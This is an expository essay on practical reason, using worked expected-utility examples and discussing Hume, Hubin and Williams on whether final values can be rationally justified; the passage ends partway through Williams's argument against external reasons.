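# Values without rational justification, and what makes an action best

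## The question and its terms

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines practical reason roughly as the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do. Few philosophers doubt that it covers means. For example, a person who wants to be in Paris by noon can reason well or badly about which train to take. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning can also show that someone is right or wrong to want an end for its own sake. If it cannot, people hold their deepest values without rational justification, and it becomes hard to say what makes one action better than another.

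### One choice, two people

Marta and Idris are engineers at the same firm, which has offered each of them a post abroad. They agree on the facts and the odds. If an engineer goes, there is a 60% chance that the project succeeds and the post becomes permanent, and a 40% chance that the firm cancels the project and calls everyone home after a year. If an engineer stays, there is a 90% chance of keeping the present job and a 10% chance that the home office closes.

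They differ only in what they care about. Marta cares most about building things that nobody has built before, Idris about living near his parents. Each scores the four outcomes from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Marta's scores look like this:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Post becomes permanent | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Go | Home after a year | 0.4 | 30 | 12 |
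| Stay | Present job carries on | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| Stay | Home office closes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

And these are Idris's:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Post becomes permanent | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | Home after a year | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| Stay | Present job carries on | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Stay | Home office closes | 0.1 | 70 | 7 |

Marta and Idris face the same odds. For Marta, going adds up to 72 and staying to 36, so going is best for her. For Idris, going adds up to 20 and staying to 97, so staying is best for him.

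Beliefs still matter here, though more for Marta than for Idris. If Marta came to think the project had less than about a 9% chance of success, staying would score higher for her too. Nothing Idris could learn about the project would change his choice, because even if it were certain to be cancelled, going would score only 50 points for him, against 97 for staying. Evidence could lead them to the same action without giving them the same values.

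A *final value* (or final end) is something an agent cares about for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Building new things is one of Marta's final values, and living near his parents is one of Idris's. Idris's job has mostly *instrumental value* for him, because he wants it to pay for a flat ten minutes from his parents and would want it much less if they moved away. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sources of Morals* that usefulness is only a tendency to produce some end, so anyone wholly indifferent to the end would be indifferent to the means.

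The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that causes an end or helps make it up, as playing one measure helps make up playing a sonata. Idris wants to be close to his parents, and having Sunday lunch with them is part of that closeness rather than something that produces it later.

The remaining terms belong to decision theory, the formal study of choice. A *preference* is a comparative ranking: Marta prefers carrying on in her present job to coming home from a cancelled project. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers represent the agent's preferences, and a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which such an assignment exists. *Expected utility* is the sum that the tables carry out:

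$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability the agent gives to *o* if she takes *a*, and *u(o)* is the utility of *o*.

These utilities are not amounts of pleasure. Doubling all of Marta's utilities and adding 10 would change her totals to 154 and 82 but leave the ranking the same, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. For the same reason, Idris's 97 and Marta's 72 don't show that Idris stands to gain more by staying than Marta does by going.

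A *best action* is an available action that no other available action beats by a stated standard. On the maximizing conception of practical rationality, as Wallace and Kiesewetter call it, the standard is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own preferences and beliefs. By that standard, going is best for Marta and staying is best for Idris, and there is no contradiction in saying both. Someone may still object that one of them is using the wrong standard, for example that Idris is wasting a talent or that Marta is neglecting people who need her. Philosophers disagree about whether such an objection could ever be correct.

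### What is coherent and what there is reason to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that someone might be asking when they ask whether it would be rational for Marta to go. The first is whether going would *cohere* with her other attitudes. The second is whether she has *reason* to go, which is what she wants to know when she deliberates and what a friend tries to answer when giving her advice.

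The answers can differ even when nobody disputes the values. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. Mixing it with tonic and drinking it fits what she wants and believes, but given the facts, she has no reason to drink it.

A harder example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that he will do so if and only if he forms the intention to press a certain button, and he forms it. His attitudes cohere perfectly. According to *desire-based theories*, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present desires for things in themselves, so the madman ought to press. According to *value-based theories*, a person's reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whether or not she wants it, so presumably he ought not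 to. Defenders of both views can agree that he is coherent, so his coherence cannot settle their disagreement.

People can also be incoherent in pursuing good ends. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way considers someone who has time to visit either the beach or the mountains, but not both. Both are worth the trip, but she would be incoherent if she intended to visit both while knowing that she couldn't. The fault lies in the combination of intentions. Way observes that desires aren't constrained in this way, since it isn't irrational to want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see the last showing of a film. Marta can therefore miss her family badly and still take the post without being incoherent. She would be incoherent only if she intended both to take it and to be at lunch every Sunday.

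Preferences can also be incoherent. Suppose she preferred bridges to tunnels, tunnels to dams, and dams to bridges. No utility function could represent these preferences, because bridges would need a higher number than tunnels, tunnels a higher number than dams, and dams a higher number than bridges. Nobody could fill in the table for such a person, regardless of how valuable they thought bridges were.

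Coherence also doesn't determine which attitude a person should give up. Way imagines a student who intends to pass a class and believes that she can do so only by cheating. She could make her attitudes coherent by cheating, but she could also do so by giving up the intention to pass, and it would be odd to conclude that she ought to cheat just because she intends to pass. Some philosophers doubt that people always have a reason to be coherent at all. Wallace and Kiesewetter cite Niko Kolodny's argument that they do not.

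All this matters for the word "irrational", because critics of a value can mean at least four different things by it.

People who say a value has no rational justification may mean that it *lacks justification*. Idris may never have asked himself whether living near his parents is worth giving up a career, and so has no reasons to offer, though someone else might give him excellent ones. The claim that the value *cannot be justified* is much stronger, because it means that no reasoning could show the value to be worth holding. Rational justification in this sense differs from explanation. Growing up in a close family may explain how Idris came to hold the value, but it leaves open whether he does well to keep it.

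A critic who calls the value *contrary to reason* makes a different claim, that reasoning counts against it and Idris is making a mistake. This doesn't follow from the fact that nobody could justify the value, though people easily infer it. A preference for pistachio over vanilla may be impossible to justify, but nobody infers that vanilla was the correct choice. Hume addressed both claims when he wrote that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion free of false beliefs and ill-chosen means.

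The last charge is that the value is *incoherent* with the agent's other attitudes. This charge applies to a set of attitudes, so it cannot be made against a value on its own.

A few inferences among the four do hold. If nobody could justify a value, then nobody has, and if reasoning counts against a value on balance, then it does not support that value on balance. But getting from "contrary to reason" to "incoherent" takes a further argument, and some philosophers, including Humeans and Kantians, offer one. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that, on their view, what a person has reason to do is whatever she would want or intend to do if her attitudes were fully coherent. If they are right, either the madman is incoherent somewhere or he has reason to press the button.

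### Where the questions stop

If someone asks Marta why she wants the post, she will mention the project, a tidal barrage of a new design. If they ask why she wants to work on that, she will say that nobody has built one. If they ask why that matters to her, she may well run out of answers. They can question each answer in the same way, so the series of answers must stop at something she wants for no further reason, return to something she has already mentioned, or go on forever.

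Aristotle rejected the endless series near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain". This is attractive because a chain made up entirely of means seems to depend for its value on an end it never reaches. At most, though, the argument shows that every chain stops somewhere. It doesn't establish the single chief good Aristotle wanted, since Marta's chains might stop in five different places.

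Circles of ends face a similar difficulty. Suppose a man wants money to stay healthy, health to work, and work to earn money. If Hume is right that indifference to an end brings indifference to the means, this man could become indifferent to all three at once, and no remaining end would give him a reason to object. A defender of circles can reply that ends might support one another without any of them coming first, as some philosophers think beliefs do. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 24% of the 950 academic philosophers who answered the matching question about beliefs in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward coherentism, the view that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Only 2% favoured infinitism, the view that the chain of reasons has no last member.

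That leaves the chains that stop, where "no further reason" is ambiguous. When Idris says that he wants to live near his parents and that this is the end of the matter, he means that he doesn't want it for the sake of any further end. He may still have reasons for wanting it. He might add that they brought him up, or that closeness of this sort is a good thing in any life. Neither remark names another goal that the lunches serve; each is meant to show why the lunches are worth wanting. So the regress of ends can stop at a final value while the demand for justification continues. Any plausible account of action will include final values, and the dispute is over whether any reasons support them.

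Humeans answer that reasoning can neither support nor fault a final value in itself, and that nothing is missing when the questions stop at one. Kantians answer that the nature of rational willing requires some ends and forbids others, so anyone who wills anything at all takes on commitments she cannot disown. Realists answer that facts independent of desire make some things worth wanting and others not, so a person can be mistaken about her final ends. The deliberative view holds that people's final ends are often too vague for the questions to have really stopped, and that further reasoning can make those ends more definite or change them.

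Wallace and Kiesewetter discuss all four under slightly different headings. They associate the Kantian answer chiefly with Christine Korsgaard and the realist one with Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon. They cite Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson for the idea that reasoning can specify unclear ends.

The PhilPapers survey gives some idea of how opinion divides. It asked respondents whether their view of practical reason was Aristotelian, Humean or Kantian. PhilPeople lists 888 answers, and another 249 people skipped the question or said they were unfamiliar with it. About 39% accepted or leaned toward the Aristotelian option, 31% the Humean and 19% the Kantian. Respondents could endorse more than one option, and the shares fall to 34%, 28% and 16% if we count only those who chose one.

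These options match the four positions badly. There was no option for realists or for people who think deliberation reaches final ends, and "Aristotelian" can mean several things. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe one view inspired by Aristotle on which practical reflection aims at acting well as a person, in the way a virtuous person would. A philosopher who holds this view accepts a standard for ends that doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and so is probably closer to the realists than to the Humeans. If most of the Aristotelians meant something like that, about half of the respondents chose a view on which reasoning can criticise some final ends, and a little over a quarter chose the view that it cannot.

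## Hume's argument that reason cannot judge final ends

Philosophers who think that reasoning cannot criticise final ends usually draw on a few pages of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacked the common view, in philosophy and in ordinary life, that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that virtue consists in letting reason win. He set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an act of will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He then added an argument about truth that bears more directly on whether anyone can justify a final value.

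Hume used "passion" more broadly than people do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains it as what people today would call emotions, feelings and desires. In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume lists desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear among the passions that arise immediately from pleasure or pain. He used "reason" to mean only the ability to find out what is true, and much of the argument depends on that narrow sense.

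### Facts that move nobody

The opening argument runs as follows:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or works out matters of fact, such as what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas never leads to action by itself. It does so only by helping people to work out causes and effects.
3. Learning that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both.
4. So reasoning alone never produces an action or an act of will.

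To support the second premise, Hume describes a merchant adding up his account with someone. The sum is pure arithmetic, but the merchant does it because he wants to know how much money will settle the debt.

For the third, suppose a colleague tells Marta and Idris that the concrete planned for the tidal barrage cracks in cold seawater. Marta starts looking for another mix, while Idris does nothing. They have learned the same fact about causes, but only Marta wants the barrage to stand. In Hume's account, an impulse begins with something that pleases or pains a person and then spreads to whatever would bring that thing about or prevent it. Reasoning identifies what would do so, but it doesn't produce the impulse.

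Hume usually traced the impulse to a prospect of pleasure or pain, but his argument doesn't depend on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also recognised instincts that don't come from pleasure or pain, such as the desire for good to come to people we love.

The argument is valid, but Millgram (1995) objects in *Was Hume a Humean?* that the first premise begs the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning thinks people can reason their way to a new intention as well as to a new belief, and will say that Hume has omitted a third kind of reasoning.

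The appeal to indifference is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that some beliefs don't move some people, not that no belief could ever start a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume seems to say, earlier in the *Treatise*, that beliefs about future pleasure or pain cause passions. He also held that only experience can show what causes what, so he could hardly rule out in advance that some belief might produce a desire on its own.

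Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, defends Hume with an example in which she discovers a cherry pie on a table and walks over to it. The discovery was necessary, since she wouldn't have gone to the table without it. But she holds that only her desire for pie pushed her there, because the same discovery would have done nothing if she hadn't wanted any. One might reply that the desire wouldn't have taken her to the table either if she hadn't known about the pie. Still, the desire alone might have set her looking for one.

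This seems right about pies, but it's less clear how it applies to someone who has never wanted pie and starts to want it when a friend describes the taste. Hume can answer that she already wanted pleasant things in general. But then he must claim that every new desire comes from an older one, and it's hard to see what evidence could show this.

Even if the argument succeeded completely, final values would still be open to criticism. People pick up many beliefs without reasoning, from their parents or from a fright, and can still use reasoning to show that those beliefs are false. Similarly, they might use reasoning to find fault with a desire that didn't come from reasoning.

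### Calm passions

The next argument builds on the conclusion of the last:

1. Only a contrary impulse can oppose or slow the impulse of a passion.
2. If reasoning could supply a contrary impulse, that impulse would produce an act of will whenever it operated alone.
3. Reasoning alone cannot produce an act of will.
4. So reasoning alone cannot oppose a passion.

Hume then draws his most famous conclusion, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The argument for this conclusion is only as strong as its third premise, which depends on the opening argument, so any doubts about the opening argument also apply to the conclusion.

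An obvious objection comes from experience. Suppose the firm doubles its salary offer to Idris. He is excited for a week, then thinks it over and declines. He would probably say that reason got the better of him, and most people would know what he meant.

Hume answers that people in this position mistake calm passions for reason. These passions are real desires, but they "produce little emotion in the mind", so people know them mainly by their effects. They include instincts such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning usually produces little feeling too, and people tell their mental states apart by how they feel, so they confuse the two. On this account, Idris's steady attachment to his parents outweighed his excitement about the money, even though he felt the excitement much more strongly.

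A calm passion can therefore be a strong one. Hume says that what people call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and that nobody has it all the time. The same passion can be calm or violent. For example, he counts resentment among the calm instincts, and a paragraph later he describes the violent resentment he feels when someone injures him.

This explains the experience of self-control without giving reason any force of its own. But someone who thinks that Idris simply saw that staying was better, and acted on what he saw, would also expect him to feel little while doing so. The explanation is therefore not independent evidence for Hume's view, and Hume needs his opening argument to rule out this other account.

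### Why a passion cannot be false

So far Hume has been arguing about what causes people to act. His third argument concerns what it would take for a passion to conflict with reason at all:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it is false, and it is false only if it represents something and disagrees with what it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

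In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume concludes that passions cannot be "either contrary or conformable to reason", and he extends this conclusion to volitions and actions. This is the argument that bears most directly on final values. If it works, reason can neither support nor criticize any of them.

Hume's claim that actions cannot be true or false mattered in his disagreement with Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. According to Piper, Clarke held that right actions fit their circumstances by relations much like those in geometry, so that willing an action one recognises as wrong is self-contradictory. Wollaston held that moral actions assert truths and immoral ones contradict themselves. If Hume is right, Wollaston's theory fails immediately.

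Hume allows that a fear or desire can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a man fears a burglar but has only heard his cat. Or a person may choose means that won't achieve her end, because she has misjudged causes and effects. Hume gives the example of a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but is really disagreeable. Someone who wants it is mistaken about its taste and may also be mistaken about how to reach it, and Hume insists that these are the only two kinds of mistake possible.

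In both cases, Hume says, the fault strictly speaking lies in the judgment, not the passion. Once the person sees the mistake, the passion gives way. Suppose Idris wants to stay in his town because he thinks his parents will always live there, and then learns they have bought a house on the coast. His desire to stay may well disappear. His desire to live near his parents remains, and nothing he has learned counts against it. If Hume is right, reasoning corrects desires only in this way.

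Hume is probably too confident that the passion gives way. Millgram notes that elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume expects someone who has set out for a place to keep wanting to get there after the trip has lost its purpose.

Hume then gives three examples of preferences that are not contrary to reason. In the best known, someone prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". In the other two, a person chooses his total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and prefers what he admits is his lesser good to his greater one.

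The finger example works only if the man's preference is a final one. If he minded the scratch because it might become infected, he would be making a mistake about means, since the end of the world would destroy the finger too. He has to mind the scratch for its own sake and not mind losing everything else. The stranger example shows that Hume isn't defending selfishness, because the man in it accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

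The most ordinary of Hume's three examples is preferring what one admits is the lesser good. A woman might stay up watching television before an interview, knowing that she would be better off asleep. Because she admits this, she has no false belief for reasoning to correct. Hume finds such a choice no more mysterious than a one-pound weight raising a hundred pounds because of where it hangs.

Hume's argument does not make the three preferences acceptable. He says that actions can be laudable or blameable even though they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. He can therefore call the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger a monster, but he can't accuse him of an error of reasoning.

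### Wanting something

The weak point of the third argument is its second premise. Idris's desire to live near his parents seems to be about something, since we can state what he wants, and someone else could believe that he does live near them. Hume denies this, saying that being angry no more refers to anything else than being "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high" does.

The comparison with height is hard to accept, because height isn't about anything, whereas people are angry at someone and about something, and even thirst seems to be a desire for drink. Hume's account of means also appears to require that desires have objects. Marta has to know what would count as getting what she wants before she can find the means to it. If her desire had no object, as her height has none, no discovery about concrete could help her satisfy it.

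Millgram explains why Hume nonetheless found the premise natural. In the *Treatise*, Hume treats thoughts as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. The same picture of a golden mountain might serve as a belief or as a mere fancy, so Hume needs something other than content to tell them apart. He uses vivacity, roughly the brightness of the picture, which is greater in a belief than in a fancy.

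But brightness comes only in degrees, and desire doesn't fit anywhere on the scale. If desires were brighter than beliefs, enough evidence for a belief would turn it into a desire, and if they were dimmer, losing confidence in a belief would do the same. The problem goes away if desires aren't pictures at all. Since reasoning works on pictures, it then can't be applied to desires.

Few philosophers now accept this theory of thought, and Millgram concludes that those who reject it shouldn't expect to borrow Hume's argument. He adds that Hume later admitted, in an appendix to the *Treatise*, to an error about vivacity, and that the arguments that depended on it don't reappear in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*.

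Modern Humeans usually try to repair the argument with an idea that philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and now call *direction of fit*. Two drawings of Marta's barrage could be identical even though one is the design and the other is a survey made after construction. If both drawings show six gates but the barrage has five, the surveyor has made a mistake and should correct the survey. The design isn't inaccurate, and if anything needs correcting, it's the barrage.

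Beliefs are like the survey in that they are meant to match the world, while desires are like the design, which the world is meant to match. This lets a Humean give up the strange claim that desires have no content. Idris's desire represents him as living near his parents, but if he doesn't live near them, the desire is unsatisfied rather than false.

The repaired argument shows only that a desire isn't mistaken just because things aren't as the person wants them to be. To reach Hume's conclusion, it also needs the premise that an attitude can be rationally criticised only for being false. Hume asserts something like this when he calls reason "the discovery of truth or falshood", but Millgram asks why anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously should agree. The comparison with drawings doesn't support this premise either, because engineers criticise designs all the time. A design for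 a barrage that would flood the town behind it is bad, even though it doesn't misrepresent anything.

Intentions make the gap easier to see. They have the same direction of fit as desires, since a person who intends to visit the beach is supposed to make it true that she visits it. Yet a person is incoherent if she intends to visit both the beach and the mountains while knowing that she can't do both. Philosophers disagree about why such combinations are faulty, but if they are, an attitude can have the direction of fit of a desire and still be open to rational criticism. A Humean could accept this and say that the criticism applies only to combinations, but that doesn't follow from direction of fit.

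The repair also does not address beliefs about value. "Living near one's parents is worth wanting" has the direction of fit of a belief, so it can be true or false. If it were true, it might justify Idris's desire. To resist this, Humeans have to argue that there are no such truths, or that such truths would give no reason to anyone who lacked the desire.

Finally, some attitudes seem to fit in both directions. Millgram asks why a state of mind couldn't both be guided by the world and guide action, as emotions appear to do. Fear of a dog responds to the danger and also makes a person back away. Humeans can divide the fear into a belief that the dog is dangerous and a desire not to be bitten, and point out that someone could have either without the other. This works well enough for fear of a dog, but other cases, such as a friend's sense that she must help, may or may not divide the same way.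 That depends on what people's minds are like, and we can't tell from the metaphor of fit.

### What Hume held

"Humean" is now often used to mean "instrumentalist", someone who thinks practical reasoning consists entirely in reasoning from ends to means. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself was an instrumentalist.

Suppose a woman wants a persimmon and works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator. She has no conflicting desires, but she doesn't form any desire or intention to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call her irrational. Millgram, who uses this example, argues that Hume would not. He says that if the opening argument is valid, its conclusion must be that reasoning never produces practical conclusions, including conclusions about means. The argument that passions represent nothing has the same consequence, since it exempts a missing desire for the means from the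 charge of irrationality as much as it does a strange desire for an end.

On this reading, Hume is a sceptic about all practical reason. Beliefs about persimmons usually affect desires because human psychology happens to work that way, and someone whose desires failed to respond would not be making a mistake. In "Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?", published in the same 1995 issue of Hume Studies as Millgram's paper, Jean Hampton also read Hume as denying that reason requires anyone to take the means to their ends, though she thought the denial defied common sense. Christine Korsgaard later used the same texts to argue that anyone who accepts reasons to take means must also accept reasons for ends.

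According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume never says outright whether failing to take a known means to an end is contrary to reason, and it isn't among his three examples. Instrumentalists can emphasise that he gives reason the job of finding means, and sceptics his argument about representation. Some readers think the sceptical view is too implausible to attribute to him. Millgram quotes Nicholas Sturgeon, who found three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise* and thought the sceptical one not worth taking seriously. Millgram replies that interpreters who correct a philosopher until he agrees with them will learn very little from him.

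The sceptical reading seems to fit the *Treatise* better, because the argument about representation covers actions as well as passions and Hume makes no exception for means. The *Enquiry* is less clear. Piper argues that both books contain what she calls the utility-maximization model, on which acting rationally means pursuing one's ends, whatever they are, as efficiently as possible. She cites Hume's remark in the *Enquiry* that reason directs impulses by showing us the means to happiness. But a sceptic can accept that remark, since reason may show us the means without requiring us to take them. Millgram himself suggests that Hume had become more open to instrumental reasoning by the time of the *Enquiry*.

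Piper has a stronger case against interpreters who think that Hume had an account of rational final ends. They are responding to a real difficulty, which is that if reason cannot judge final ends, we cannot use it to criticize John Rawls's imaginary man who wants only to count blades of grass, or Howard Hughes, who wanted to lie drugged in a dark room watching old films. These interpreters point to Hume's calm passions and to his "steady and general view", which corrects for the biases of a person's own position. Piper concludes that the texts don't support this reading and that the difficulty remains for Hume.

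The calm passions are poor evidence for such an account. Hume introduced them to explain why people wrongly think reason is at work, and a desire to count blades of grass could be as calm as any other. In the *Enquiry* he says that ultimate ends "can never, in any case, be accounted for by reason".

Piper finds the same view in Francis Hutcheson, an earlier critic of the rationalists. Hutcheson argued that if reasons moved us to adopt an ultimate end, we would want that end for the sake of something else, and so on without limit. This assumes that every reason for an end is a further end, but Idris's reason, that his parents brought him up, is not an end.

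The economist Robert Sugden thinks that all attempts to find a theory of rational choice in Hume are misguided. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues that Hume explained how people come to act and that this explanation is complete without a theory of rationality. He also considers Hume's picture of desire compatible with current experimental psychology and behavioural economics, rather than merely outdated.

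Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, contrasts Hume's psychology with decision theory. Decision theorists describe an agent as consulting a settled stock of preferences and beliefs when she has to choose. In Hume's psychology, one feeling or idea brings on another by association, and what a person wants depends on what has just passed through her mind rather than on any settled stock. If desires are feelings without content, they can clash unpleasantly, but it isn't clear what mistake the person has made.

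Sugden finds that Hume departs from this argument in one place, his theory of justice. There, Hume says that people who choose a smaller benefit now over a larger one later are making an error, and he treats their far-sighted preference as the true one. Sugden concludes that Hume's own theory of mind doesn't support this. Hume's example of the lesser good also counts against it, because there he refused to call a preference for the lesser good contrary to reason.

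If desires have a direction of fit, they have content, and we can ask whether a person could have everything she wants and whether one set of numbers could represent all her preferences. Hume's passions have no content, so they leave little room for either question. A philosopher who wants to keep Hume's conclusion about final values and also use the utility tables for Marta and Idris therefore needs another source for the rules of coherence.

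## The modern Humean view: values need no justification to give reasons

Most Humeans today don't rely on Hume's theory of the passions. They accept that desires have content, and they think reasoning requires people to take suitable means to their ends, which Hume may have denied. They keep Hume's claim that a final value needs no justification, and they add that it can still give the person who holds it reasons to act. If they are right, Idris has reason to stay because he cares about living near his parents, even if nobody could show that this is worth caring about.

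Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, divides the Humean view into two claims. *Pure instrumentalism* holds that anyone who has a reason to bring about an end also has a reason to take the means to it. The *thesis of desire-based reasons* holds that all such reasons come ultimately from what the agent happens to desire, value or care about. Realists and Kantians can accept pure instrumentalism, which is neutral about where reasons come from, but they reject the thesis of desire-based reasons.

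Even pure instrumentalism seems to have counterexamples. Suppose a man badly wants his estranged brother to respect him, and a surgeon offers to produce that respect by operating on the brother's brain. The man may think he has no reason at all to accept. Hubin answers that the man wanted only respect he had earned, and the operation isn't a means to that. This seems right, and it means a utility table has to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. But if we may always add detail to a person's ends, we might end up describing them so that anything he did would serve them.

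### A rule that nobody could break

Some critics think the whole Humean view has this fault. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) illustrates their complaint with the king in *The Little Prince*, who claims to rule the universe but commands only what would happen anyway. He orders the sun to set at sunset, and when the prince can't stop yawning, the king orders him to yawn. If Marta's values were simply whatever her behaviour revealed, the advice to serve her values would be just as empty.

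Hubin agrees that one theory has this result. The doctrine of *revealed preference* holds that preferring one thing to another is just choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that on this definition a person can hardly fail to maximize her own utility, except by choosing inconsistently. Hubin argues that she can't fail even then. Arnold is at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. He pays to go from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the Jacuzzi. He ends up where he started with three dollars less, but he enjoyed each room and did nothing irrational. Someone with cyclical preferences could make the same payments. If preference were only behaviour, the two people's preferences would not differ, so no behaviour could show that anyone's preferences were incoherent.

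Hubin concludes that Humeans should give up revealed preference and treat values as psychological states distinct from behaviour. People can then fail to serve their values in several ways. He describes a woman, Amelia, who keeps saying things that start fights with her mother, although she doesn't want to fight. Her own values count against these remarks. Suppose she tries hard to keep the peace, hoping that her mother will become less overbearing. If what she wants for its own sake is a healthy relationship, and only standing up to her mother would produce one, her values also count against keeping the peace, even though she does it deliberately.

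Amelia could even have reason to get rid of a final value. If a healthy relationship is out of reach and she keeps spending all her time on it, she would achieve more of her other ends by no longer caring about it. But a Humean cannot say that the value is mistaken in itself. Hubin argues that requiring a theory to have this implication assumes that Humeans are wrong. This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, because a standard by which we can condemn Amelia's remarks, her plans and even her attachment is nothing like the king's commands.

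The reply works only if valuing something involves more than being disposed to pursue it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off, and he couldn't see how this gave him any reason to do so. Hubin answers that such a disposition is not a value, just as a person's tendency to fall asleep in department meetings doesn't show that he values sleeping there.

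Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, suggests what the missing element might be. On his account, a person wants something for its own sake if the thought of it, clearly and vividly grasped, would please her more than the thought of its opposite. A plumber can love his children while thinking only about a dripping tap, because the thought of their happiness would please him if it came to mind. He can also want things other than pleasure, such as flowers growing on his grave. Fehige thinks that if someone were asked whether it was wise to buy a certain painting, "Yes, for I had a tendency to" would be a bizarre answer, but "I had set my heart on it" would not.

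If Quinn's man were delighted by the thought of radios playing, Fehige would say that he had a reason to turn them on. He says the same of someone who has truly set her heart on counting blades of grass, as long as nothing else she cares about is at stake. This view is harder to accept when a man is delighted by the thought of other people suffering. A Humean has to say that he has a reason to hurt people, though she can add that he is cruel and that everyone else has reason to stop him.

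### Where reasons start

Christine Korsgaard has objected that ends cannot pass reasons on to means unless there are already reasons for the ends. Hubin sets out the difficulty as three claims:

1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends cannot convey reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Nobody can rationally evaluate an end in itself.

Together, these claims imply that practical reason never endorses anything. Humeans are committed to the first and third, so Hubin rejects the second by comparing reasons with laws.

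A parking rule may be valid because a council made it under powers it received from a legislature, and the legislature's powers may come from a constitution. This can't go on forever, so there must be some basic rule that no further law makes valid. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought the basic rule had to be valid too, and since he could find nothing to make it so, he said its validity is presupposed. H. L. A. Hart thought this was a confusion, because the basic rule is the test of whether other rules are valid and exists because people accept it, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is valid itself. He compared Kelsen's answer to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length.

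Hubin thinks of final values as Hart thought of the basic rule. Idris's attachment to his parents is a brute fact about his psychology, neither rational nor irrational. Staying is *rationally advisable* for him because it serves this attachment, and to be rationally advisable is just to be related in the right way to such facts. The attachment doesn't need to be rational itself to make staying advisable.

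This answers the regress, but Hubin admits that it has a drawback. A person can see that he has a legal reason to do something and rightly decide that the reason doesn't matter. Similarly, Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. Someone who calls an action rationally advisable recommends it from the standpoint of the agent's own values, and may recommend something else from another standpoint.

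The comparison with law shows that a standard can be based on a fact nobody has justified, but it doesn't show that this is the standard people have in mind when they ask what they have reason to do. When Idris wonders whether to stay, he already knows that staying serves his attachment, and he may be wondering whether to keep acting on it. Hubin could reply that the standpoint is made up of Idris's own values, so he has a special relationship to it that he doesn't have to the law. That probably explains why the advice would move him, but a realist will still ask whether it should move him.

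### Williams on the petrol and the army

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) argues that all reasons are *internal*, meaning that they depend on the agent's existing motivations, and that there are no *external* reasons, which would hold regardless of those motivations. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways as motivations, as well as desires. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from the motivations she already has could lead her to do it.

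The example of petrol mistaken for gin comes from Williams. If people had reason to do whatever they believed would satisfy their desires, the man in his version would have a reason to drink the petrol. Williams denies that he has one, although the man's desire and belief would explain his drinking it. Williams says a desire gives no reason when it rests on a false belief, or when the person is wrong to think the action would satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin, and drinking it would not get him the gin he wants.

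Williams thinks deliberation includes more than finding the means to an end. A person can work out how to fit two projects into one year, or decide what would make an evening entertaining. She can also imagine something in more detail and find that she no longer wants it, or that she wants something new.

Williams tests the view on Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no sound deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family must then mean that he has an external reason. Williams's argument against such reasons runs roughly as follows:

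1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. Only something that motivates him could explain his enlisting, so he would have to acquire a new motivation.
3. He would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family's speeches had moved him.
4. Correct deliberation has to start from the motivations he already has.
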